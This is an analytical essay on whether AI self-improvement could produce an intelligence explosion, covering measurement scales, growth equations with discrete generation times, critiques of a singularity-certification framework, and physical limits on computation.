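Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion requires room for higher intelligence and also his proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability. Chalmers lets δ be the amount by which the first AI system above the human level surpasses its creator, and he counts a later system as "significantly" more intelligent than its creator only if the gain is at least δ. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the gains might keep shrinking and approach a limit. Chalmers correctly replied that the definition of δ rules this out, but McDermott can still deny that every system will achieve a gain of δ. Chalmers agrees that this is the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article focused on it.

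The premise also depends on the scale. Suppose that people score 1,000 on some test, that each generation of machines scores 10% more than the last, and that superintelligence means 100 times the human score. The machines reach that score in 49 generations.

If we replace every score with its base-10 logarithm, people score 3 and each generation adds about 0.041. A score 100 times the human one is then 300, which takes more than 7,000 generations to reach. The machines are the same, but their percentage gains now shrink from the start, so the gains no longer look proportionate. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one measure, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. He therefore restricts it to measures that fit our intuitive judgments of intelligence. Those judgments come from comparing people and animals, so they are a weak guide to machines far above us.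 It would be safer to ask what the 49th generation could do.

Chalmers offers another version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and a second ability that people care about, such as a kind of reasoning. The second doesn't have to rise in proportion to the first, as long as a high enough level of the first would bring any given level of the second. This weaker link still holds if the abilities are measured on a logarithmic scale, but programming skill must still increase in proportion to its current level from one generation to the next. Which abilities have such a link is also an open question. Chalmers finds it more plausible for science than for happiness.

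His direct evidence for proportionality is thin. He says that even among humans, small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and that it can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all.

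Thorstad also objects that large gains in inputs may bring only small gains in intelligence. This is separate from his argument that good ideas become harder to find. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

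The results for chess and Go are in Elo ratings, and Ord points out that an Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's strength. In the Elo model, the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. On the usual chess scale, 400 extra points multiply a player's strength by ten. A program that gained 400 points every decade would improve linearly in Elo and exponentially in strength, and Ord sees no agreement about which description is more natural.

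This considerably weakens Thorstad's board-game evidence. The other three tasks don't use Elo, but a measure with a maximum can't grow exponentially for long. The percentage of correct forecasts, for example, can't exceed 100%, however intelligent the forecaster becomes.

Thorstad's stronger argument doesn't depend on Elo. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would be 33 million times as intelligent as they were. Anyone who believes this has to explain what kind of intelligence they mean, and why more of it would make a machine proportionately better at designing machines. Someone who picks the scale on which growth looks fastest can't assume it has the same effects as growth on another scale. Likewise, a skeptic can't take a logarithm and then call the gains small.

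### When a score goes to infinity

Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has consistently grown exponentially. One candidate is now the time horizon published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is roughly how long people take to do the tasks that it can complete with a set level of reliability. Ord notes that time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster, but he doubts that they are the right measure for tracking an intelligence explosion.

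Suppose, as a simplification, that a system makes mistakes at a constant rate and fails a task if it makes any. With one mistake per 10 hours of work, its horizon, the task length it has a 50% chance of completing, is about 7 hours. With one mistake per 1,000 hours, its horizon is about 690 hours. This hundredfold increase corresponds to a rise in success on one-hour tasks from 90% to 99.9%. If the system made no mistakes, its horizon would be infinite.

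Such a system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of professional computer work in METR's tests. As Ord says, it might still be unable to keep learning on the job, or to learn from few examples, or to be creative. Another system might also solve much harder computer problems with less computing power. (In practice METR couldn't observe an infinite horizon anyway, because its tasks only go up to 16 hours.)

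Ord compares this to an episode in physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which a quantity became infinite at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates and would disappear in different ones. The infinity at the center of the black hole remained. An infinite time horizon would be like the infinity at the event horizon, because the percentage of tasks completed would only reach 100.

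To separate real disagreements from artifacts, Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. A score and its logarithm are similar, since the logarithm passes 50 as soon as the score passes 10^50. Growth can be super-exponential by one similar measure and only exponential by another, but if it is singular by one, meaning that it passes every finite level before some fixed date, it is singular by the other. Hutter's I and 1/(1 − I) aren't similar, because 1/(1 − I) grows without bound as I approaches its maximum of 1. So researchers looking for singular growth can use either a measure or its logarithm, but it matters a great deal whether the measure has a maximum.

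Two open-ended measures can also fail to be similar if one is narrower than the other. Ord's example is effective compute, which could in theory grow without limit while broader ability leveled off.

None of this helps people choose the right measure. Researchers disagree about whether intelligence is what a system can do or, as François Chollet argues, how efficiently it learns to do new things. Even if they agreed, they would still have to decide how much each ability should count.

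### Limits that hold on any scale

Changing the numbers on an intelligence scale never changes whether a system wins or loses, so some limits don't depend on the choice of measure. Ord lists several that would apply even to an optimal reasoner.

Even the most intelligent agent could lack information. In Legg and Hutter's coin game, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time, and no amount of intelligence improves on that. Legg and Hutter also describe a stranger who puts twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Every "Yes" wins the note and every "No" loses it, so by the thirteenth note an intelligent person says "Yes" without hesitation. But the stranger shoots anyone who says "Yes" to that note, so a less intelligent person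 who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive.

Chaotic systems are hard to predict because small errors in measuring them grow rapidly. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days. Other agents can be as hard to predict as chaotic systems, especially if they learn of a prediction and try to prove it wrong.

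Some games are also lost from the start for one of the players. In one such game, two players start with two equal piles of stones and take turns removing as many as they like from one pile. Whoever takes the last stone wins. The second player can always win by copying each move in the other pile, so a child who knows this trick will beat any superintelligence that has to go first.

An intelligent agent can sometimes avoid these limits by changing the problem. It could run an experiment to get the missing information, build something that doesn't depend on the weather, or insist on going second. How much this helps depends on the problem, and experiments take time however intelligent the experimenter is.

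## Growth equations: when improvement speeds up and what stops it

Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on how much each gain in ability helps with the next one. The simplest equation for this is

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is the machine's ability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a positive constant. The growth exponent, p, determines the strength of the feedback. When ability doubles, the speed of improvement stays the same if p = 0, doubles if p = 1, and quadruples if p = 2.

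If ability starts at A₀, the solutions are:

- For p below 1, A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p)). In the long run, ability grows like a power of time, such as √t for p = −1 or t² for p = 1/2.
- For p = 1, A(t) = A₀e^(kt), which is exponential growth.
- For p above 1, the first formula still holds, but 1 − p is now negative, so the bracket shrinks. It reaches zero at t* = A₀^(1−p)/((p−1)k), and ability passes every finite level before then. This is singular growth.

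Doubling times make this easier to see. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. For p = 2, if the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months, then three months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The table shows other cases in which the first doubling takes a year:

| Growth exponent p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ability after 10 years (start = 1) |
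|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 times as long | 5.6 |
| 0 | 2 times as long | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 26 |
| 1 | the same | 1,024 |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | about 65,000, and infinite at 14.9 years |
| 2 | half as long | infinite at 2 years |

Ability has no ceiling in any row of the table. Even at p = −1, where every gain makes the next one harder, ability eventually passes any given level. Ord points out that this results from the power law, and that more flexible equations can easily have ceilings.

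In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones show how automation could raise p above 1. If machines replace all human researchers, better technology produces more wealth, and that wealth pays for more machine researchers, which improve the technology further. In the simplest version, p = 1 + φ, where φ is positive if existing ideas make new ones easier to find and negative if they make new ones harder to find.

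There is evidence that φ is low, because innovation seems to be getting harder. Aghion and colleagues consider two explanations, with different implications for AI. If people need ever longer to learn what others have already discovered, a machine that can absorb far more knowledge might escape the problem. If the easy ideas are running out, machines will have the same difficulty as people. (Researchers usually estimate p from the past productivity of research.)

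### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Progress doesn't have to follow a power of A. For any rule dA/dt = f(A), gaining a small amount of ability dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the total time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if f(A) is positive at every level from the starting point up and this integral is finite. If f(A) falls to zero at some level, ability can't get past it. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the integral is 1, so ability becomes infinite at t = 1. For f(A) = A, the integral is infinite, and growth is only exponential.

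The rule f(A) = A log A lies in between. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, so ability never becomes infinite. Under this rule, each squaring of A takes the same time, about 0.69 units. A machine that starts at 10 goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. After ten squarings, or about seven units of time, it reaches 10^1024.

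The roboticist Hans Moravec explored this boundary in some short notes, including *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He found there that f(x) = x(1 + log x) gives this kind of growth, while squaring the bracket produces a singularity at t = 1. He had earlier been surprised that an exponent of 2 produced a singularity, and then found that any exponent above 1 does, although an exponent of 1.01 delays it to t = 100.

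Aghion and colleagues had also distinguished growth rates that rise without limit from output that becomes infinite at a fixed date. In one of their examples, machines make all the goods while technology advances at a steady exponential rate. As wealth grows, there is more to invest in machines, and each machine also becomes more productive, so the growth rate rises exponentially. Output never becomes infinite, because technological progress doesn't speed up.

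Something like A log A could also arise in AI research. Ord suggests that A might be the number of AI researchers, each contributing in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. But growth could drop below this narrow range if ideas became even slightly harder to find. Ord would consider the range interesting but minor if improvement were continuous.

### When improvement comes in rounds

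Improvement happens in steps, though, because someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord's main result is that these delays change which kinds of growth are possible.

For example, suppose each round of improvement takes a year and adds A² to a machine's ability, A. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in the first five years. After ten years it is a number with 209 digits. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², ability would reach infinity after one year, but this machine's ability is still finite after any number of years.

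A fixed generation time rules out singular growth, however large the gains are. Only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. The same is true if generation times vary but never fall below some minimum, such as a day or a second.

For singular growth, the generation times have to shrink toward zero fast enough. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

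1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
2. The gains from the rounds add up to infinity.

If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish within a finite time, and their combined gains take ability past every level. If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen by any given date. If the second fails, the total gain is finite, so ability has a ceiling.

Growth can be singular even if the gains shrink from round to round. In Ord's example, a machine whose nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to its ability has singular growth, because all its rounds together take about 100.6 years. A machine whose nth round takes 1/n years never does, even if each round multiplies its ability by 2^A, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

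But if both machines start at 1, the first machine's ability is a 620-digit number after just over two years, while the second has gained only about 69 points after 50 years. Singular growth can therefore be very slow until shortly before it becomes infinite, and growth that never becomes infinite can still be extremely fast.

Continuous equations leave all this out because in them every gain, however small, immediately helps produce the next. This simplification is often harmless. When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 meters away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, and a smooth curve describes this well. But rounds of AI development can last months or years, so a smooth curve may describe them less well.

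A short doubling time isn't enough for singular growth either. If the generation time stays at a year but the gains per round grow without limit, the average doubling time still falls toward zero. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

### Solomonoff's example

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described an early version of this process in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). He assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every four years when the number of computer scientists stays the same, and that the rate of progress is proportional to that number. Once machines can do the work of computer scientists, money spent on computers adds more scientists, who make computers cheaper, and so the next machine scientists are cheaper too.

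Solomonoff's equations reach infinity at a date that depends on spending. If a year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human community at the initial price, they get there in four to five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Solomonoff wrote that such results usually show that the equations are breaking down, but he still expected the community's capacity to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

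Ord uses a simpler version in which AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, at which point computing speed is infinite.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models computers that produce the knowledge used to speed up computers. In the model, if computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If computing power grows as the square of knowledge, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. A singularity therefore doesn't require computing power to grow exponentially with knowledge.

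A similar contrast appears when improvement comes in rounds. If the first round takes two years and the nth generation of machines works n² times as fast as the first, infinitely many rounds fit into 3.3 years. If the nth generation works only n times as fast, 83 rounds take ten years and about 12,400 take twenty, and the number of rounds finished by any date is finite.

Now suppose that no round can be shorter than three months, perhaps because factories and training runs can't go any faster. The first four doublings finish after 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, as before, and the rest follow every three months. By the end of year 5 there have been 9 doublings, so computers are 512 times as fast as at the start. If the technology has room for 13 orders of magnitude of improvement, or about 43 doublings, it reaches that limit after about 13.5 years.

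The minimum length of a round makes an enormous difference:

| Shortest possible round | Speed-up by the end of year 5 | Time to gain 13 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 times | about 44 years |
| 6 months | 64 times | about 24 years |
| 3 months | 512 times | about 13.5 years |
| 1 month | 262,144 times | about 7 years |
| No minimum | infinite at year 4 | just under 4 years |

At the original pace of one doubling every two years, the same improvement would take about 86 years. So a three-month minimum rules out singular growth but allows progress that is, on average, more than six times as fast as the original pace.

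Some rounds could be much shorter than a month. An AI agent can take just seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the program that feeds it instructions and lets it use tools. Ord expects such quick rounds to stop producing improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same. Other rounds could take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. AI might shorten these slow rounds considerably, but probably not to zero.

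### How growth levels off

In the example above, computers improve at full speed until they hit the ceiling. A more realistic model slows them down as they approach it. The standard way to do this is to subtract a damping term from the equation for exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

This is logistic growth, and K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, the damping term reduces the speed of improvement by 1%. When A is half of K, the term halves the speed, and when A reaches K, improvement stops.

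Suppose damping works this way in the example with three-month rounds, where computers become 16 times as fast every year, and the ceiling is ten trillion times the starting speed. For almost 12 years, damping reduces growth by at most 1%. By then computers are 100 billion times as fast as at the start, which is 1% of the ceiling. They reach 99% of it about 3.3 years later.

Damping can also turn singular growth into growth toward a ceiling. In the equation dA/dt = A² − A³/K, with A starting at 1 and the same K, ability would become infinite at t = 1 without the second term. With that term, ability passes K/2 within a few trillionths of a time unit of t = 1, then levels off at K. So an equation with a singularity might predict the date of an explosion well but be completely wrong about how high ability goes. A minimum generation time, however, changes the date as well.

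Ord combines the two kinds of limit into a sequence of phases:

- Phase 0: people do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
- Phase 2: the rounds can't get any shorter, and ability grows exponentially at a much faster pace.
- Phase 3: ability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

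In the example, phase 1 lasts 3.5 years, phase 2 lasts until about year 12, and phase 3 continues from then on. About 10 of the 13 orders of magnitude come in phase 2, when growth is only exponential.

Ord finds this sequence plausible, but it depends on each round multiplying ability by a constant factor. Growth in phase 2 would be linear if each round instead added a constant amount, or if the percentage gains shrank quickly enough. For example, if the first round doubles ability, the second raises it by a half, the third by a third, and so on, then ability after n rounds is n + 1 times its starting level. In 13.5 years, 54 three-month rounds would multiply ability by only 55.

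### What measurements can show

Measuring p over a finite range of ability, such as the early stages of self-improvement, can't show whether growth will be singular without an assumption about what happens later. Suppose the speed of improvement is proportional to A² until ability reaches a million, and to A after that. Growth looks singular at first but becomes exponential. If the order is reversed, growth looks exponential at first but becomes singular. Someone who has measured ability only up to a million can't rule out either change.

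An exponent p that always stays above 1 doesn't guarantee that ability becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord gives the example of a machine whose monthly growth rate starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points each month. Its ability grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is about 1,300-fold in the first year. If we calculate p from the slope at any point on this curve, it is always above 1 but approaches 1 over time, and ability never becomes infinite.

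The differences can also be too small to measure. At A = 1,000,000, the rules A log A and A(log A)² have local exponents of 1.07 and 1.14. Only the second leads to singular growth, and measurements of AI ability are unlikely to be precise enough to tell them apart.

Ord still regards an exponent above 1 as some evidence for singular growth and an exponent below 1 as some evidence against it. He suggests also looking at how the exponent is changing, and at how far and how fast generation times can fall. A demonstrated minimum generation time would be much more informative than another estimate of p, because it would rule out singular growth whatever happened to p later. Even a local estimate of p may help predict how much faster AI will improve over the next few years.

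### Can resource limits rule out an explosion?

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose a way to certify that growth won't be singular, using records of power, data transfer and test scores. They write I for ability and assume that

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t)

The first factor, Φ(I), accounts for more capable systems making better use of the same resources. The second factor, φ(t), is the limit set by those resources. Electrical power, memory speed and the speed of data connections each limit how many bits a data center can process. Jafari and colleagues calculate φ(t) by multiplying the tightest of these limits by a maximum gain in ability per bit.

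They prove that if the total of φ over any finite period is finite, and the integral of 1/Φ(I) up to infinity is infinite, ability can't become infinite in a finite time. Dividing by Φ(I) and integrating shows that the integral of 1/Φ from the starting ability to the current one is at most the total of φ so far. That total is finite at any date, so the current ability must also be finite.

The theorem is correct, but its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about Φ. If Φ(I) = I² and resources are constant, with φ = 1, a machine starting at I = 1 could still reach infinite I at t = 1. Limits on power and bandwidth therefore rule out singular growth only if we already know that better software can't keep getting enough further improvement from the same resources. Whether it can is one of the main things people disagree about.

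Measuring Φ doesn't solve this problem, because the condition depends on Φ's behavior all the way to infinity. Jafari and colleagues also propose testing whether p is above 1, and if the test fails to show that it is, they count the result toward a certificate of safety. Suppose the estimate is 1.3 with a standard error of 0.25. This isn't significantly above 1 at the usual 5% level, so it would count toward the certificate even though the best guess for p is well above 1. Noisier data would make the certificate easier to get, because they increase the standard error.

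Another difficulty is that their scale for ability has a finite maximum. The scale is based on how far a system's error on a fixed set of tests exceeds the lowest possible error, so a system that reached the lowest possible error on every test would have the highest possible score. Ability therefore can't go to infinity on this scale, with or without a limit on power. Rescaling the errors on individual tests can also change p, although they claim it doesn't. If a score grows exponentially, p is 1, but its logarithm grows linearly, so for the logarithm p is 0.

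One of their worked cases also appears to be wrong. They conclude that ability stays finite when investment becomes infinite at a fixed date, provided that p is at most 1. But in the equation dI/dt = I/(1 − t), p is 1 and investment becomes infinite at t = 1. If I = 1 at t = 0, the solution is I = 1/(1 − t), which also becomes infinite at t = 1.

The framework treats improvement as continuous by letting the time between updates shrink to zero, and it leaves delays for future work. Delays matter because, by Ord's theorem, growth can't be singular if there is any minimum time between updates and each update adds a finite amount. This holds whatever the values of Φ and p.

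Even if singular growth is ruled out, progress could still be too fast to manage. The example with three-month rounds would meet Ord's condition for avoiding infinite growth, yet computers would become 16 times as fast every year. Ord adds that AI could be dangerous even if it made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, because every year would bring a decade of progress.

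## Physical limits on what matter and energy can compute

A growth equation can include a ceiling without specifying how high it is. Physics provides numerical limits, but they apply to computation and only indirectly to intelligence. The main ones are the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, the maximum number of operations per second that a given amount of energy can support, and the maximum number of bits that fit in a given space.

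### Energy, speed and memory

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that this always releases heat. The laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into the same state, so the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 has to go somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The minimum amount is

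k_B T ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 1.5 × 10^−13 joules for one arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers, which is enough to erase 50 million bits at that minimum. Fetching a bit from main memory takes over 30 times as much energy as the arithmetic. On Earth, cooling the computer doesn't get around the limit. The minimum energy for erasing a bit at 3 kelvins is a hundredth of that at room temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump the heat back up to room temperature.

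The limit on speed comes from quantum mechanics. To perform an operation, a machine has to change from one physical state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds for this, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A machine can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule. These joules only have to be present in the machine, which can use them again and again, whereas Landauer's joules turn into heat. Using more processors doesn't raise the total, because each gets a smaller share of the energy and runs more slowly. (Some physicists have since argued that energy alone doesn't limit the speed of a quantum computer without further assumptions, for example about how densely it can store information.)

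Jacob Bekenstein found that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can store at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a one-liter sphere, the limit is about 10^42 bits. Only a black hole reaches this limit, and ordinary matter stays far below it.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd applied these limits to a one-kilogram, one-liter computer. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules. If all that energy went into computing, the machine could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a limit about a quarter as high for the same mass, but Lloyd notes that critics thought limits of that kind were based on a misreading of the uncertainty principle.

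To use all its energy, the computer would have to convert its entire mass into radiation at about 590 million kelvins, which could store 2 × 10^31 bits. Lloyd compares this memory to a thermonuclear explosion, and nobody knows how to contain such radiation in a liter, let alone program it.

Correcting errors would be just as hard, because the computer would have to erase its mistakes and could shed the resulting heat only through its surface. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even then, it would need a power supply of 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

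The speed of light would also keep its parts from working closely together. A signal takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimeters, and in that time every bit could change ten billion times. Compressing the kilogram into a black hole would remove the delay but reduce the memory to about five petabytes, and the black hole would evaporate in around 10^−19 seconds.

Lloyd's more modest design stores one bit on each atomic nucleus of a kilogram of ordinary matter and performs about 10^40 operations per second. It could not run nearly that fast if every operation erased one bit, because at room temperature the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, more than 150 times the sunlight that falls on the Earth. For machines that people might build, heat is a much tighter limit than the Margolus–Levitin theorem.

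Signal delays matter more as machines get larger. A signal takes about 17 minutes to cross the diameter of the Earth's orbit, so a computer of that size could do an enormous amount of computation, but it could not act as one fast thinker and would be more like Hutter's society of minds.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of three input pairs, so the gate loses the information about which pair it received. A Toffoli gate avoids this by keeping both inputs and flipping a third bit only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the same answer as the AND gate, and the outputs still determine the inputs.

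In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that computers could perform every computation reversibly. The machine saves its intermediate results, copies the final answer, and then runs the whole computation backward until its working memory is blank again. Only the answer eventually needs to be erased. In principle, the machine can return the energy used in each step to a battery.

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing as the only way around Landauer's limit. It requires extra memory and extra steps, and energy losses approach zero only if the machine runs very slowly. Errors must still be erased, which takes the full energy set by Landauer's limit. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste less energy than ordinary ones, so the idea works to some extent, but it is too early to count on it to improve energy efficiency by many orders of magnitude.

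### How much room is left

Lloyd's limits are too remote to say much about the next few decades. In 2025 Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill made rougher but more useful estimates of how far each of the three feedback loops could go. They put the room for improvement at about 13 orders of magnitude for software, 6 for chip technology and 5 for chip production on Earth, with 9 more from capturing all the Sun's energy. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) now puts software at about 12, with a range of 9 to 15:

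| Source of improvement | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | about 6 | 18 |
| Chip production on Earth | about 5 | 23 |
| Chip production with all the Sun's energy | about 9 more | 32 |

The estimate for chip production is the simplest. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought assumes this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude. The Sun emits roughly a billion times more energy than that, which adds the other nine orders of magnitude. Using 3,000 times the world's present energy would take about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet, so these figures are outer limits and don't indicate how quickly anyone could build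 so much.

Forethought uses Landauer's limit, about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule, to estimate how far chip technology can improve. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one must erase at least eight bits, which Forethought rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's level of roughly 10^13.

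Ten erasures per operation is optimistic. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has hundreds of gates, and most of them discard information. At 300 erasures per operation, the room for improvement would shrink to five orders of magnitude. Getting down to ten would require partly reversible circuits. Forethought also cites an estimate from Epoch AI that present chip technology can improve only about 200-fold, so most of that improvement depends on a kind of chip that doesn't exist yet. Past changes of this kind weren't unusually slow. Computers doubled their energy efficiency every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*. At that rate, 6.5 orders of magnitude would take 34 years.

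The software estimate matters most for a fast explosion, because the software loop needs no new factories, but it has the weakest support. It has two parts:

1. A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations during a lifetime of learning. Forethought guessed that training GPT-6, which was then hypothetical, would take 10^29. If each of GPT-6's operations were only as useful as one of the brain's, software could improve by five orders of magnitude just by learning as efficiently as people do.
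2. The brain isn't the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives on focused study, much of what they learn from is of poor quality, and evolution had to work with biological materials. Forethought credits these and similar factors with another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.

Nobody has measured how many operations a brain performs, and estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. The comparison also assumes that GPT-6 would be about as capable as a person per operation, which Forethought admits is only a rough guess. The second part is weaker still. It came from asking people how much they thought software could improve beyond the brain and having others review the answers, as the author explained in the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. He called the estimates of the limits "especially speculative" and agreed that the true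 uncertainty was much wider than his model assumed.

The figure of 12 or 13 summarizes informed opinions, and it could be too high or too low. There are good reasons to think the brain's learning could be improved upon, but they don't establish whether the improvement would be a hundredfold or a trillionfold.

The time needed to reach the limit depends much more on the pace of progress than on the limit's exact height. If software efficiency tripled every year, improving it by 13 orders of magnitude would take about 27 years. At ten times that pace, a gain of almost 60,000-fold each year, it would take under three years. If the estimate of the limit were wrong by three orders of magnitude, the first figure would change by about six years and the second by less than eight months.

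These enormous factors may also correspond to fairly few steps in ability. If every three orders of magnitude still bring a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, software alone has room for about four more such jumps, and all 32 orders of magnitude would give ten or eleven. The result could still be far beyond human ability. Forethought adds that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reached any physical limit.

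### Endless thought from finite energy

Every star will eventually burn out, but the physicist Freeman Dyson thought that intelligence might continue forever. In *Time without end* (Dyson, 1979), he considered a universe that expands and cools forever, and assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on what it is made of. Minds could then move into new bodies that worked at ever lower temperatures.

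On Dyson's assumptions, halving a mind's temperature halves both the energy each thought needs and the speed of thinking, so the mind needs a quarter of the power. But the maximum power that a given amount of matter can radiate as waste heat falls to an eighth, so a mind that kept cooling would eventually produce heat faster than it could lose it.

Dyson's solution was hibernation. A society would think for a while, then sleep while its radiators carried on working. In his main example, both the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake fall in proportion to t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. This has two consequences:

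- The rate of thinking falls as t^(−3/4), so the total amount of thought grows as t^(1/4), which has no limit.
- The power used falls as t^(−9/8), and adding this up from now to the end of time gives a finite total.

A society as complex as humanity in the 1970s could live forever on about 6 × 10^30 joules. Dyson compares this to the Sun's output over eight hours, though at its present brightness the Sun emits that much in four to five hours.

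Thought would become extremely slow. If the society had completed a certain number of thoughts by the time the universe was 16 times its present age, it would have completed twice as many by 81 times its present age and three times as many by 256 times.

A society could also think forever without becoming ever more intelligent. Dyson noted that a society with a fixed number of atoms could build only a finite digital memory. By the counting argument for machines of fixed size, its intelligence would have a limit, however long it lived. He proposed using analog memory, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expanded, the society could measure the angle more precisely and so store more digits in it. But this capacity would grow only as the logarithm of time.

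### A limit on all future computation

Two decades later, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The usual explanation is dark energy, a form of energy that fills empty space. If its density never changes, distant galaxies will eventually move away too fast for any signal to pass between them and us, and we will be able to reach only a finite region.

Such a universe also has a minimum temperature, because its horizon gives off faint radiation. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, point out that Dyson's scheme therefore fails. The minimum is only about 3 × 10^−30 kelvins, but because of it, erasing a bit always takes at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of erasures.

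Krauss and Starkman also argue that the scheme would fail without acceleration:

- A hibernating society needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy, and any clock made of finitely many parts will eventually break while there is nobody awake to repair it.
- A civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy, whatever the geometry of the universe, because expansion spreads matter out faster than anyone can gather it.
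- Reversible computing doesn't help indefinitely. A mind with finite memory must erase old records to make room for new ones, and if it never does, it can only rearrange the same data.

The alarm clock problem seems the least fundamental of these, since it depends on what engineers could do over extremely long periods. The argument from memory is harder to rebut and the most relevant to intelligence. Krauss and Starkman think civilizations could last for more than 10^50 years, and perhaps 10^100, before such limits ended them.

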